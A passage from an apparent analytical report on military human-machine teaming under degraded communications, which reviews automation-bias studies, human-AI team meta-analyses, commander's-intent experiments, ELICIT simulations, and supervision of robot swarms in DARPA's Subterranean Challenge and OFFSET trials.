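Kahn and colleagues hope that military education can reduce automation bias, and there is some evidence that practice with an aid that sometimes fails does. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but this did not prevent every error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

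General training in AI may not be enough to stop people from relying on wrong machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors could consult a chatbot's recommendations on six cases. The experimenters put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others.

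The doctors knew about AI's faults in general but still missed particular ones. The result may differ from West Point's because the advice was harder to check. A cadet could compare an aircraft's tail with a guide, while a doctor had to reason through a whole case. To get the benefit of failure training, an army would have to make its aids give commanders bad advice during exercises and accept that this would ruin some of them.

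### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Even with these remedies, adding a person to a machine may not improve the decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something, such as a text or an image.

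A person using a machine aid can be right more often than the person alone but less often than the aid alone. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%. If the person overrides the aid in a random quarter of cases, the pair is right in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 70% = 77.5% of cases. To beat the aid, the person has to override it mainly when it is wrong.

When the person alone was better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is poor. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed the average result. This is discouraging for these remedies, though the experiments used them in very different ways.

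The findings support letting the aid make the decisions it makes better than the person. In war, reasons to keep a person involved anyway include law, responsibility and the chance that a deception will fool the software. The aid may also lose its advantage. If jamming cuts its accuracy to 60% and the person still overrides it in only a quarter of cases, the pair's accuracy falls to 62.5%, which is worse than the person would do alone. An army that gave a decision to the machine because of tests with good data would need a way to return it to a person.

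### How few experiments degrade the information

Very little of this research covers degraded information. The harder aircraft rounds hide part of the picture, the pothole study changes the weather, and the convoy study uses old reports. In the combat identification study, a missing reply can mislead. None of these experiments delays, cuts or corrupts the messages between a person and the aid partway through a task. The meta-analysis covers about a hundred experiments, mostly on subjects such as medical images, text and forecasts, with complete, timely data.

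In the West Point experiment, the condition closest to a lost link is the one in which the team could not reach the participant. Participants learned this only after they had answered, and they could not change their answers, so the condition cannot show how people perform after losing an aid they have come to depend on.

The same task could test this with small changes. The aid could be right 90% of the time for twenty rounds and then, without changing its appearance, start using outdated data. Only some participants would get a warning that its data had stopped. Counting the rounds before each person stopped following the aid would show how fast trust adjusts when a link fails, and whether a warning speeds this up. Restoring the data later would show how long people keep ignoring an aid that has become reliable again.

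## Experiments on directing people and robots over poor links

Experiments on directing a force degrade the messages more often than experiments on machine advice do, but many use software in place of people. One of the most useful experiments involves no machines. It puts officers in a situation their orders did not cover and tests whether they choose what their commander would have wanted.

### Acting on a commander's intent

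Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, ran an experiment with four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back. An investigator read all the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company's mission, though the company could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly easily and had to decide what to do next. The written intent contained enough information to deal with both.

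The battalion commanders said what they expected their company commanders to do. The company commanders thought aloud on video as they chose a response. The battalion commanders then watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their intent.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, giving 32 responses in total, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%). Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those 17. In three, the company commander had stayed in place only because he misread the situation, so the match was luck. In the other three, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines." That left 11 real matches, or 34% of all responses.

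Company commanders who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. Those who didn't match generally didn't mention the intent. One chose a move the company had no time to complete. A few would not act until they had more information, which under jamming could mean not acting at all. Some overlooked reports they already had about the enemy, and some kept to their assigned mission while events next to them put the battalion's larger aim at risk.

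The orders were part of the problem, because their statements of intent often prescribed a method step by step, which doesn't help once a step is blocked. Shattuck and Woods also warn that a commander and a subordinate may use the same word differently, and that the subordinate has to apply it later, in a situation the commander never pictured. They suggest checking understanding with hypothetical situations. The briefings back to the battalion commander had evidently not been enough. Longer service under the battalion commander did not seem to help either, although it ranged from a week to 21 months among the officers.

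The 34% figure measures how often officers understood the commander's intent. Adding the three lucky matches gives 44%, which measures how often they did what the commander wanted, for whatever reason. Both figures are imprecise. Even if the 32 responses had been independent, which they were not, the true rate behind the 34% could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. The surprises were also designed to be hard, so neither figure applies to everyday decisions.

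The study measured agreement, and a company commander who disagreed might sometimes have had the better idea. It also lacked a benchmark for agreement. Two battalion commanders with the same order might not agree much more often than this, and one commander might give a different answer a week later. Still, these were trained officers from one army who had the order in writing, so the earlier delegation example's assumption that a machine would misapply intent 10% of the time looks optimistic for any task likely to produce surprises.

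### Piecing together a threat

Commanders send their intent down before contact is lost, but reports also have to travel up and across the force. Researchers have mostly studied this reporting with a computer game, the International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust* (ELICIT). It is free to researchers who agree to run baseline trials of a strict hierarchy and of its opposite, the edge, and to share their results.

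*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) describes the standard game. Seventeen players receive 68 short facts about an imaginary terrorist plot, four each over ten minutes. Nobody's four facts are enough to work out who will attack what, where and when, so players must pass facts to each other or post them on shared screens. In the hierarchy, one leader oversees four teams, one for each part of the question, and a team sees only its own screen. In the edge organization, nobody is in charge and everyone sees all four screens.

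Leweling and Nissen ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. Players in the edge organization answered about nine minutes sooner on average than those in the hierarchy, with no significant difference in accuracy. The edge was about 14 minutes faster when players could also send each other their current guesses. Without this sharing, the two were about equally fast, though that comparison was between doctoral students and students with special operations or intelligence backgrounds.

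The scoring probably favoured the edge, because it averaged the answers of all players. A hierarchy is meant to get the answer to its leader, so it can succeed even if an analyst in the "when" team never learns who the attackers are. For a force with unreliable links, the more useful result may be that a group that switched from edge to hierarchy took about 22 minutes longer in its next session, then recovered. Only one group made that switch, so the size of the delay is uncertain, but the result suggests that a force planning to change its arrangement when links fail should practise the change.

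All the links in the earlier sessions worked. *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* (Bernier, Chan and colleagues, 2013) pooled six simulation experiments that included bad conditions, three of them versions of ELICIT. Each experiment tested two to five command arrangements against up to 100 combinations of problems, such as slow networks and low trust. An arrangement's score was the share of combinations in which the force still succeeded.

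More networked arrangements succeeded in more conditions. Bad conditions pushed all the arrangements away from their intended patterns by similar amounts, so keeping to those patterns better does not explain the advantage of the more networked ones. Of the three features that Alberts and Hayes use to describe an arrangement, the spread of decision rights was the strongest predictor of success. The spread of information and the frequency of interaction were not statistically significant at the usual threshold once the analysis controlled for decision rights.

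That fits the theory that a commander should settle decision rights before the links fail. But the analysis rests on only 21 combinations of arrangement and experiment, and Alberts, who co-wrote it, helped develop the theory. Decision rights also stayed fixed throughout each run in all six experiments, so none tested a force that redistributes authority when it loses contact.

### Late messages and lost messages

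Chan and Ivanic (2010), in *Connections between communications and social networks using ELICIT*, studied message delay and message loss separately. They replaced the players with 68 software agents that could share facts only with agents nearby, as if by short-range radio. The agents had two hours to solve the plot. Messages took between eight seconds and five minutes to arrive, and between 0% and 90% of them never arrived.

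Performance held up fairly well until about half the messages were lost. Delay did more damage, and once it passed about 30 seconds, scores dropped sharply whatever the rate of loss. Chan and Ivanic had expected the opposite. They explain that the agents kept sharing the same facts, so a lost message usually got through later. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts deliver the message 94% of the time, but repeating it doesn't shorten the delay.

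These results may not mean that losing messages is better than delaying them, for two reasons. First, jamming often blocks all messages for a while, and sending four copies during a ten-minute blackout is no better than sending one. Second, the delay in the experiment may have been harsher than that of a slow radio link. A delay of 30 seconds per step should hardly matter by itself in a two-hour task, since a fact that passes through six agents arrives only three minutes late. But Chan and Ivanic created the delay by setting how long an agent took to share each message. If the agent could not start its next message during that time, the setting also reduced the number of messages sent, and the result would partly reflect low capacity.

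Agents with longer radio range did worse. They heard from more neighbours and received, on average, about 58 facts every five minutes, more than they could process. People might filter better than these agents, or might stop reading sooner. Either way, a headquarters that gets all its links back at once could be similarly overloaded.

### How many robots one person can supervise

An operator's attention is limited too. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, a number known as fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. The formula is

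fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a robot runs for 120 seconds alone and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others while it runs, so the fan-out is seven. If a slow link stretches each interaction to 60 seconds, because the operator has to wait for pictures and confirmations, the fan-out falls to three. If better software then lets each robot work alone for 600 seconds, the fan-out rises to eleven over the same slow link.

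| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Average wait if requests come at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good link | 120 s | 20 s | 7 | 32 s |
| Slow link | 120 s | 60 s | 3 | 48 s |
| Slow link, more autonomy | 600 s | 60 s | 11 | 129 s |

The last column shows how long robots wait for the operator, which the formula leaves out. Robots get stuck at unpredictable times and have to queue, whereas the formula assumes that each one needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before. The waits in the table come from a standard queueing model in which the times vary randomly around the averages given. With seven robots over a good link, a robot waits longer for the operator than the operator then spends helping it. In the bottom row it waits over two minutes, which is harmless for a parked supply robot but could be serious for one carrying a casualty.

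The operator also has to remember or work out what each robot was doing. If this takes another 20 seconds per visit, the fan-out over the good link drops from seven to four. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added several kinds of waiting to a simulation of identical drones, and the predicted number that one person could control fell by up to 67%. The largest cause was the delay before the operator noticed that a drone needed help. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

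Slow links need not triple the interaction time, since the operator could turn to another robot while a message is in transit. But this means more switching, and the operator needs time to catch up after each switch. Switching is better than waiting only when the delay is longer than the time needed to catch up.

Jamming also breaks the assumption that robots need help at independent times. In the river crossing, two operators supervise six robots each. If all six of an operator's robots request instructions when the links return at 14:20, and each takes 60 seconds, the last one waits five minutes. The formula is meaningless while the links are down, because it gives a fan-out of at least one however long an interaction takes, and an operator with no link can supervise no robots. Only neglect time matters during an outage, and even the robot that can work alone for 600 seconds needs help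 halfway through a twenty-minute one.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots a person can supervise varies so widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that a universal figure is impractical. Fan-out is more useful for comparing changes. In the example, raising neglect time fivefold more than made up for the slow link.

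### Delay, and the case for waiting

Delay hurts most when a person steers directly. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, had people move a pointer to a target on a screen. A lag of 225 milliseconds made the movements take 64% longer and more than tripled the errors. When delays are longer, people change their method. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell found that people operating a remote arm worked accurately but slowly, making a small move and stopping to see the result before making another.

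A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by following simple rules about their neighbours, so an operator can direct it as a whole instead of steering each robot. However, a swarm takes time to respond. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had people guide a simulated swarm to find targets. Delay made them worse at the task, but a display that predicted the swarm's current state removed this effect.

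The study also found evidence that leaving a swarm alone for a while can help, an effect Walker and colleagues call "neglect benevolence." When a swarm receives an order to turn, each robot adjusts to its neighbours until they all have the same heading. A second order that arrives while half of them are still turning can scatter the group. Fan-out doesn't account for this benefit, because it treats all neglect as something the robot has to tolerate.

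Delay makes it harder for an operator to wait long enough before correcting a swarm. Suppose an order takes 10 seconds to reach the swarm, the swarm takes 40 seconds to settle, and the picture takes 10 seconds to come back. The operator can't see the settled swarm until 60 seconds after giving the order. An operator who loses patience after 30 seconds sees the swarm as it was after only 10 seconds of turning. A correction sent then arrives after 30 seconds of turning, when the swarm might have been about to do what the operator wanted.

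In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose when to redirect a swarm that was changing shape, and compared their choices with the best possible moment. Participants learned to choose moments close to the best one, and did better when the display showed how close the robots were to agreement.

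Waiting for the robots to settle makes sense for orders that redirect or rearrange a swarm, but an order to stop before a minefield shouldn't wait. Operators therefore need to know which orders are urgent enough to justify some disorder in the swarm.

### When little information fits through the link

In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (2012), Nunnally, Walker and colleagues varied how much information a simulated swarm could send its operator. Operators did badly at the lowest of three bandwidths and well at the highest. They also did well at the middle bandwidth, because the robots combined their reports into a summary of the swarm's state.

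A message giving a swarm's centre and spread might need a hundred bytes, while updating the positions of 50 robots at a hundred bytes each takes 5,000. But a summary hides individual robots. If one of the 50 drifts 500 metres away, the centre moves by only 10 metres. Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often need to see individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault. A sensible compromise is to send the summary routinely and a separate message for any robot that strays far from the rest. A robot that has stopped transmitting cannot send that message, so the summary should also include the number of robots it covers.

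Fewer experiments with human operators cover message loss. Neither the ELICIT agent experiments nor the most recent test with real robots involved people.

### Robots that give less weight to old messages

*EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on recordings of people working together. Three robots sorted laundry by handing it to each other, loaded a box onto a cart and moved it, and handled a bundle of wires. Each robot acted on what it saw and on short messages from the others, with no central computer. They succeeded in 72.2% of trials, and in 66.7% when 30% of the messages were missing and there was an extra delay of 100 milliseconds.

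Each robot gives a message a weight of

exp(−λ<sub>u</sub>*u* − λ<sub>t</sub>Δ*t*) × sigmoid[λ<sub>q</sub>(*q* − *q*<sub>0</sub>)].

Here *u* is the uncertainty in the information, Δ*t* is the age of the message, *q* is the quality of the link and *q*<sub>0</sub> is a threshold for *q*. The λ terms set how much each factor matters, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from near zero to near one as the link improves. An old message over a bad link therefore counts for little, and a robot ignores messages that are too old. A commander should treat old symbols on a map in roughly the same way. Training also included simulated message loss.

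The drop from 72.2% to 66.7% reflects 60 successes in 90 trials instead of 65. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the results are compatible with both no loss of performance and a loss of nearly 20 percentage points. It is also unclear whether the weighting protected the robots. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that accepts or rejects each message, success fell to 45.6%, but they tested that version only with normal communications, not with the missing messages needed for the comparison.

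A tenth of a second is also short for a battlefield link, and the losses were random rather than continuous. The robots could often see their partners and the object they were handling, so they still had some information when a message was lost. Another version, with no communication between the robots, succeeded in 42.2% of trials, which is a better hint of what a complete cut might do. But that version was a separate system and did not lose its messages halfway through a task.

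The experiment provides some support for putting coordination aboard the robots. A centralised system that combined the views of all three robots succeeded in only 58.9% of trials, even with good communications. But nobody commanded the robots during the task, so the result applies only to robots completing a job they already have. The experiment did not test whether a commander could find out if they had finished or give them a different job.

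### Robots that drop out and return

Intermittent links change how many robots an operator has to watch. Hunt and colleagues tested this with 34 people online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones, in which one vanished. They then chose its colour from four options and rated their workload from one to seven.

After a small decrease in the number of drones between clips, people reported the same or higher workload than they did for that number without a change, and after a small increase, they reported the same or lower workload. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. With changes of eight or more drones, the carry-over in workload faded, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Several described large increases as stressful or disorienting.

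Hunt and colleagues suggest easing operators in with small increases. After an outage, software could return robots to the screen a few at a time. This could hide the robot that most needs help, so it would be better to show them all and highlight the urgent ones. The experiment's effects were modest, and its task, spotting a missing dot, is better left to software. An operator whose robots have just returned has to find out what happened to each one, which the experiment did not involve.

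### Measuring what the operator knows

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured how well operators understood the situation, which workload ratings do not show. The experimenters paused the task, blanked the screen and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next. Participants also rated their own understanding of the situation. The self-rating score is *U* − (*D* − *S*), where *U* is understanding, *D* is the demand on attention and *S* is the attention available. A participant who feels calm and well informed can therefore score well even if they misunderstand the situation.

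The 31 participants used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target while messages warned them of hazards. People who answered the questions better also tended to rate their awareness higher and do the task better. Noticing things and predicting what would come next mattered most for performance. But awareness alone doesn't ensure success. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a new fighter aircraft gave pilots better awareness but not better results, partly because the pilots hadn't adapted their tactics to it.

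The first method needs a change when the link is bad. If a robot's symbol is five minutes old and the robot has since moved, an operator who remembers the screen perfectly will give the wrong position because of the link. Experimenters should score each answer against both the screen and the robot's real position, and ask how sure the operator is. An operator who says "probably still by the barn, but that report is old" understands the situation better than one who gives the same position with certainty.

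### What students and simulators can show

In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues report that the same participants got more than half of the robots to the target in about 67% of tasks, and kept more than half of them active in about 94%. Most participants were students aged 25 to 34. The figures show that newcomers could use the tablet, but they can't be used to estimate how many robots a platoon would lose, because the simulator's designers decided how the hazards behaved.

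Results that depend mainly on the machines and the link should carry over best to real operations. A swarm takes the same time to settle whoever commands it, and robots have to wait for the operator's attention whether the operator is an officer or a student. Limits on how many moving objects a person can follow probably also carry over, though experience may help. The exact thresholds, including the 30-second delay at which the ELICIT agents began to fail, probably will not.

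Results that depend on what people are willing to do are the least likely to carry over from simulation to combat. A student loses nothing real when ten simulated robots are destroyed, and can wait a full minute for a swarm to settle because the student is not under fire. A commander may have soldiers behind those robots. Some commanders would then send order after order, and others would stop using the robots. Participants in a simulation also usually know what they have to deal with, while a commander has to work out whether a screen has stopped updating because of jamming, a hill or an ambush.

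Using real officers solves only part of this problem. In *Severe Decrements in Cognition Function and Mood* (2005), Lieberman and colleagues tested 31 men from an elite US Army unit during 53 hours of simulated combat in hot weather, with little sleep or food. Their reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning all declined severely, even though they faced no real enemy threat. The company commanders in the intent study had a week to write their orders and answered at their home base, yet about two thirds of their responses did not match their commander's intent.

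## Field trials of one person supervising many robots

In the field, robots fall over, get stuck and lose contact in ways that a simulator's designers did not plan. Two programmes run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested how well one person could direct a team of real robots, and both held their last big event in autumn 2021. The Subterranean Challenge sent a few robots at a time into tunnels and caves that blocked their radio signals. OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) sent up to about a hundred small vehicles through mock towns, where the network was meant to keep working.

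### The Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge was a three-year, $82 million competition to search unknown underground spaces. In the final, held in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, eight teams with physical robots each had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, ropes and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for correctly identifying an object's type and reporting its location to within five metres. Each team could send only 45 reports, which left few for guesses.

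Once the robots had entered the course, only one member of each team, the human supervisor, could communicate with them. DARPA set this rule to push teams towards robots that needed little help. Rock and corners soon cut the radio link, so some robots dropped small radios, called relay nodes, along the way to pass messages back to the supervisor.

A robot that went past the last relay had to work alone. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the winning team's supervisor could handle this. The supervisor could tell the robot to stay in contact while exploring, so that it retraced its steps whenever it lost the link. Or the supervisor could let it explore out of contact for a set time, which ranged from 5 to 13 minutes in the final. The robot then came back, which could take as long again, and sent everything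 it had found. Corbett's fictional drones follow a similar rule when jamming isolates them.

A time budget makes a robot's silence easier to interpret, because the supervisor knows that a robot with a ten-minute budget should be back within about twenty minutes. Although short trips made more work for the supervisor, the team thought they worked better than letting robots explore until the end of the run, since the supervisor could see what each robot had found and give it a new task.

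Keeping every robot in contact also had a drawback. In the first of two 30-minute practice runs, the CERBERUS team let one robot go out of range, and that robot got a foot stuck in a railway track. In the second run, the team kept all the robots in range, and they explored less. The score fell only from seven points to six, and DARPA had rearranged the course between runs, so the scores are weak evidence about which rule was better.

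### An order that only the supervisor could cancel

During the final, two CERBERUS robots ran into moving obstacles that DARPA had installed to block passages. Both eventually tried to retrace a path that was now closed, and the software let only the supervisor cancel that manoeuvre. One robot was still in contact, so the supervisor cancelled its manoeuvre and sent it to explore somewhere else. The other had no link and stayed stuck for the rest of the run, and the supervisor did not realise that it was still working.

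This is about as close as a competition gets to a controlled test of a lost link, since the two robots had the same software and much the same problem. The stuck robot could start retracing its steps without permission but could not stop. An order for a robot that may lose contact should therefore include a way out that the robot can take by itself, such as trying another route after two minutes without progress. The invented order for the river crossing lacks one, because it sends the robot back to the last place it had a signal with no instructions for a blocked path.

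### Three ways to divide the work

CERBERUS made each robot good at working alone and left coordination to the supervisor, who decided which part of the course each would search. The robots had no information about what the others had found, so two that passed through the same section could report the same object twice.

The CSIRO Data61 team, led by Australia's national science agency, had its robots divide up the work themselves by bidding for tasks, with each task going to the robot best placed and equipped to do it. The supervisor could add a task or mark an area as a priority, and the robots worked out the rest. The team called this directed autonomy. The robots also exchanged maps, so any of them could finish a branch of tunnel that another had left (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*). A robot returning to base could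 deliver another's data along with its own.

A third team, CoSTAR, gave its supervisor a software assistant. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports that this "copilot" created and scheduled tasks for both the robots and the person, treating them as one team.

These designs probably fail in different ways when links are poor. Robots that bid for tasks need to communicate with each other but can work for a while without the base. The CERBERUS robots did not depend on each other, but if one disappeared, only the supervisor could send another to take over its area. An assistant that schedules tasks from the base can use only the reports that have reached it.

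CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points, and CoSTAR scored 13. CERBERUS won the tie because it made its last successful report earlier, with more than a minute left compared with less than 30 seconds for CSIRO Data61. The scores are poor evidence about the three designs, because each team had one scored run and the teams used different robots, maps and object detectors. Sriganesh and colleagues note that CSIRO Data61 found it hard to tune the rewards that guided bidding in directed autonomy, and had to change them for different environments.

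### Why the supervisor became a bottleneck

CERBERUS scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes of the final, almost a third of the run, although its robots were still finding things. The supervisor was directing robots while working through a backlog of reports. The team had set its gas sensors to report carbon dioxide at half the concentration DARPA had specified, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 carbon dioxide reports in five minutes. Checking them at 20 seconds each would have taken ten minutes. The software queued reports in order of arrival, so a report of a survivor would have had to wait behind them.

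The fan-out formula counts the help that robots need but not the work of checking the reports they send when they don't need help. A robot that explores faster and detects more objects needs less steering but gives the supervisor more to check. Improving the robots can therefore make the supervisor's job harder unless the filtering of reports also improves.

Switching between robots took time as well. Before giving a robot a new goal, the supervisor often had to request its map or sensor data and wait several seconds for the reply over a shared link. In the last seven minutes, the supervisor stopped assigning new areas to explore and only chose which finds to report. The team used all 45 of its reports and scored 23 points, so nearly half of the reports earned nothing.

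The overload also made the links worse. CERBERUS had eight relay nodes but dropped only three, partly because the robots were working well on their own and partly because the supervisor was too busy to decide where to put more. Tranzatto and colleagues think more relays could have brought reports back sooner, but only if the robots could have placed them automatically.

Other teams tried to reduce the load on their supervisors. CSIRO Data61's robots tracked each detected object over time and sent far fewer candidates to the base. Team Explorer had helpers remind its operator of tasks, so the "single operator" did not work entirely alone. Sriganesh and colleagues, who include former members of that team, quote an analysis of the final by Timothy Chung, who managed the challenge for DARPA: "the human teammate is often the critical performance limiter."

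### What the supervisor added

If the supervisor slows the team down, the robots might do better alone. Robinson and colleagues, several of whom worked for CSIRO, first analysed four earlier one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. The CSIRO Data61 team had organised these runs after the pandemic forced DARPA to cancel its cave event. Operators steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours. The robots detected 14 of the 16 objects found, and the operator spotted the other two on the map. The operators intervened so little that it seemed possible the robots hardly needed them.

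Robinson and colleagues then ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a site in Brisbane, with a new layout each day. Two expert operators each ran every layout twice. They could direct the robots freely in the first run, but in the second they could not intervene in the robots' movements after starting them. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged robot, and one pair added a second four-legged robot. Each layout had 16 objects.

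| Missions | Found with an operator directing | Found by autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

Robinson and colleagues give the autonomous total as 81. The mission records add up to 81 only if they include two objects from mission 8 that the team reported after the 30-minute limit.

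On either count, most of the directed robots' advantage comes from missions 5 and 6. An obstacle had narrowed the entrance to one section of the course. In mission 6 a robot squeezed past it but did not continue, because the software generated no task on the far side. The operator, who could only watch, thought a couple of waypoints would have fixed the problem. Without missions 5 and 6, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80, a difference that could easily be luck. In three of the six pairs, the autonomous robots found as many objects within the time limit as the directed ones.

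So the operator's help usually made little difference, but it mattered a great deal once. This is a problem for a commander with poor links, because the link seems almost unnecessary in the average mission, and nobody can predict when the robots will need it. A brief connection every ten minutes might have been enough in mission 6, since the problem was not urgent and needed only a small correction.

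The directed teams also covered about 11% more ground. They had two safety events and the autonomous teams had three, too few to compare. The operators rated the missions they directed as significantly more demanding.

Directing the robots slowed the handling of finds. After a robot detected an object, the operator took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at the report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when only watching the robots run autonomously. Sending the report for scoring then took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. Part of this gap may come from the design of the experiment. The autonomous run always came second, when the operator had already seen the course and its objects. In those runs the operator also could not correct a wrong label or position, which left less to do before sending a report. Nobody had told the operators to hurry.

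Even with the autonomous teams, a person still checked every detection before it counted. The experiment therefore compared directing robots with leaving them alone, with a person judging what they found in both cases. It did not test poor links. Robinson and colleagues placed the relay nodes on the course beforehand because their robots could not decide where to drop them. If the link had failed, no detection would have reached the operator, and both teams would have scored nothing until it came back.

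### Learning to leave robots alone

After watching the autonomous missions, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. One concluded that the best policy was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason." The operators had underestimated the system despite having about 100 hours of experience with it each. Forbidding intervention for a few runs is an easy way to break the self-sustaining distrust that Lee and See describe. The runs also showed where distrust was justified, since one operator saw a four-legged robot walk into rough ground and fall.

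The operators recalled that on an earlier cave run they had lost confidence in the robots, taken manual control, and rolled some of them over, damaging the hardware. One operator also admitted to intervening more one day because of a bad mood.

Operators missed problems even when they were watching closely. One explained that there was no alert when a motor failed, so the only sign was that the robot had not moved. That sign becomes unreliable over a poor link.

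### A hundred vehicles and one commander

OFFSET tested much larger groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied one team's commanders during the programme's final exercise in November 2021, at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. The swarm combined small wheeled vehicles and drones, which cost from about $750 to $3,900 each.

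The commander viewed a model of the town through a virtual reality headset and gave orders called tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, each combining many tactics that the commander could start with a single signal. Drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low. This is nearly pure supervisory control, and without it one person could hardly have launched dozens of vehicles within minutes.

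Adams and colleagues measured the strain on the commander by recording heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm combined these into a workload score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores reached that level, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper gives the share as 3.2%, though the counts work out at 3.1%.

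Rain had forced the team to hold four of the twelve shifts in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles only. Excluding those shifts lowers the share slightly, to 2.9%. The vehicle count also includes simulated vehicles. On the busiest day with one commander, 103 real and simulated vehicles went out over the whole shift. The commander had sent out 74 real ones in the first 35 minutes, before the team added simulated vehicles.

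The overload figure of 3% is also imprecise, and the true share could be higher or lower. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of a person supervising one large drone. The score therefore could not rise when the commander had too much to look at, which is probably the main danger with a hundred vehicles. The noise meter failed for most of the exercise, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from its normal range. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, which would have pushed the score up.

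The commander's overload also varied over time. On 16 November, the team spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while important visitors watched. The commander was overloaded in 16% of estimates during that period, about five times the overall rate. A longer spell of overload, lasting more than three and a half minutes, came after the visitors had left, when the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled, and how many needed new batteries.

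### When the swarm's network failed

Adams and colleagues assumed that the commander would be near the battle with reliable, low-delay data links. The vehicles used a mobile phone network and needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so they lost contact from time to time and had none inside buildings. The design allowed for these losses of contact as long as the network as a whole kept working.

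On 17 November, the network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half in strong winds. The commander's longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds and came as the team restarted its software with only 30 simulated vehicles, so the number of vehicles can hardly have been the cause. At the time, the commander was creating orders, trying to send them, and talking to colleagues about why nothing was happening.

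Later in the same shift, the commander launched a mission plan with real vehicles, but the display did not receive their positions. Some of the older drones began to fall out of the sky. Colleagues asked the commander to recall that type of drone, but the commander could not do so until the position reports returned. The recall began about six minutes after the launch.

The other commander described position reports arriving at least half a minute late. The team kept giving orders even though they knew the reported positions were wrong. "We were flying blind," the commander said. At 5 metres a second, a drone travels 150 metres in half a minute, far enough to be behind a different building.

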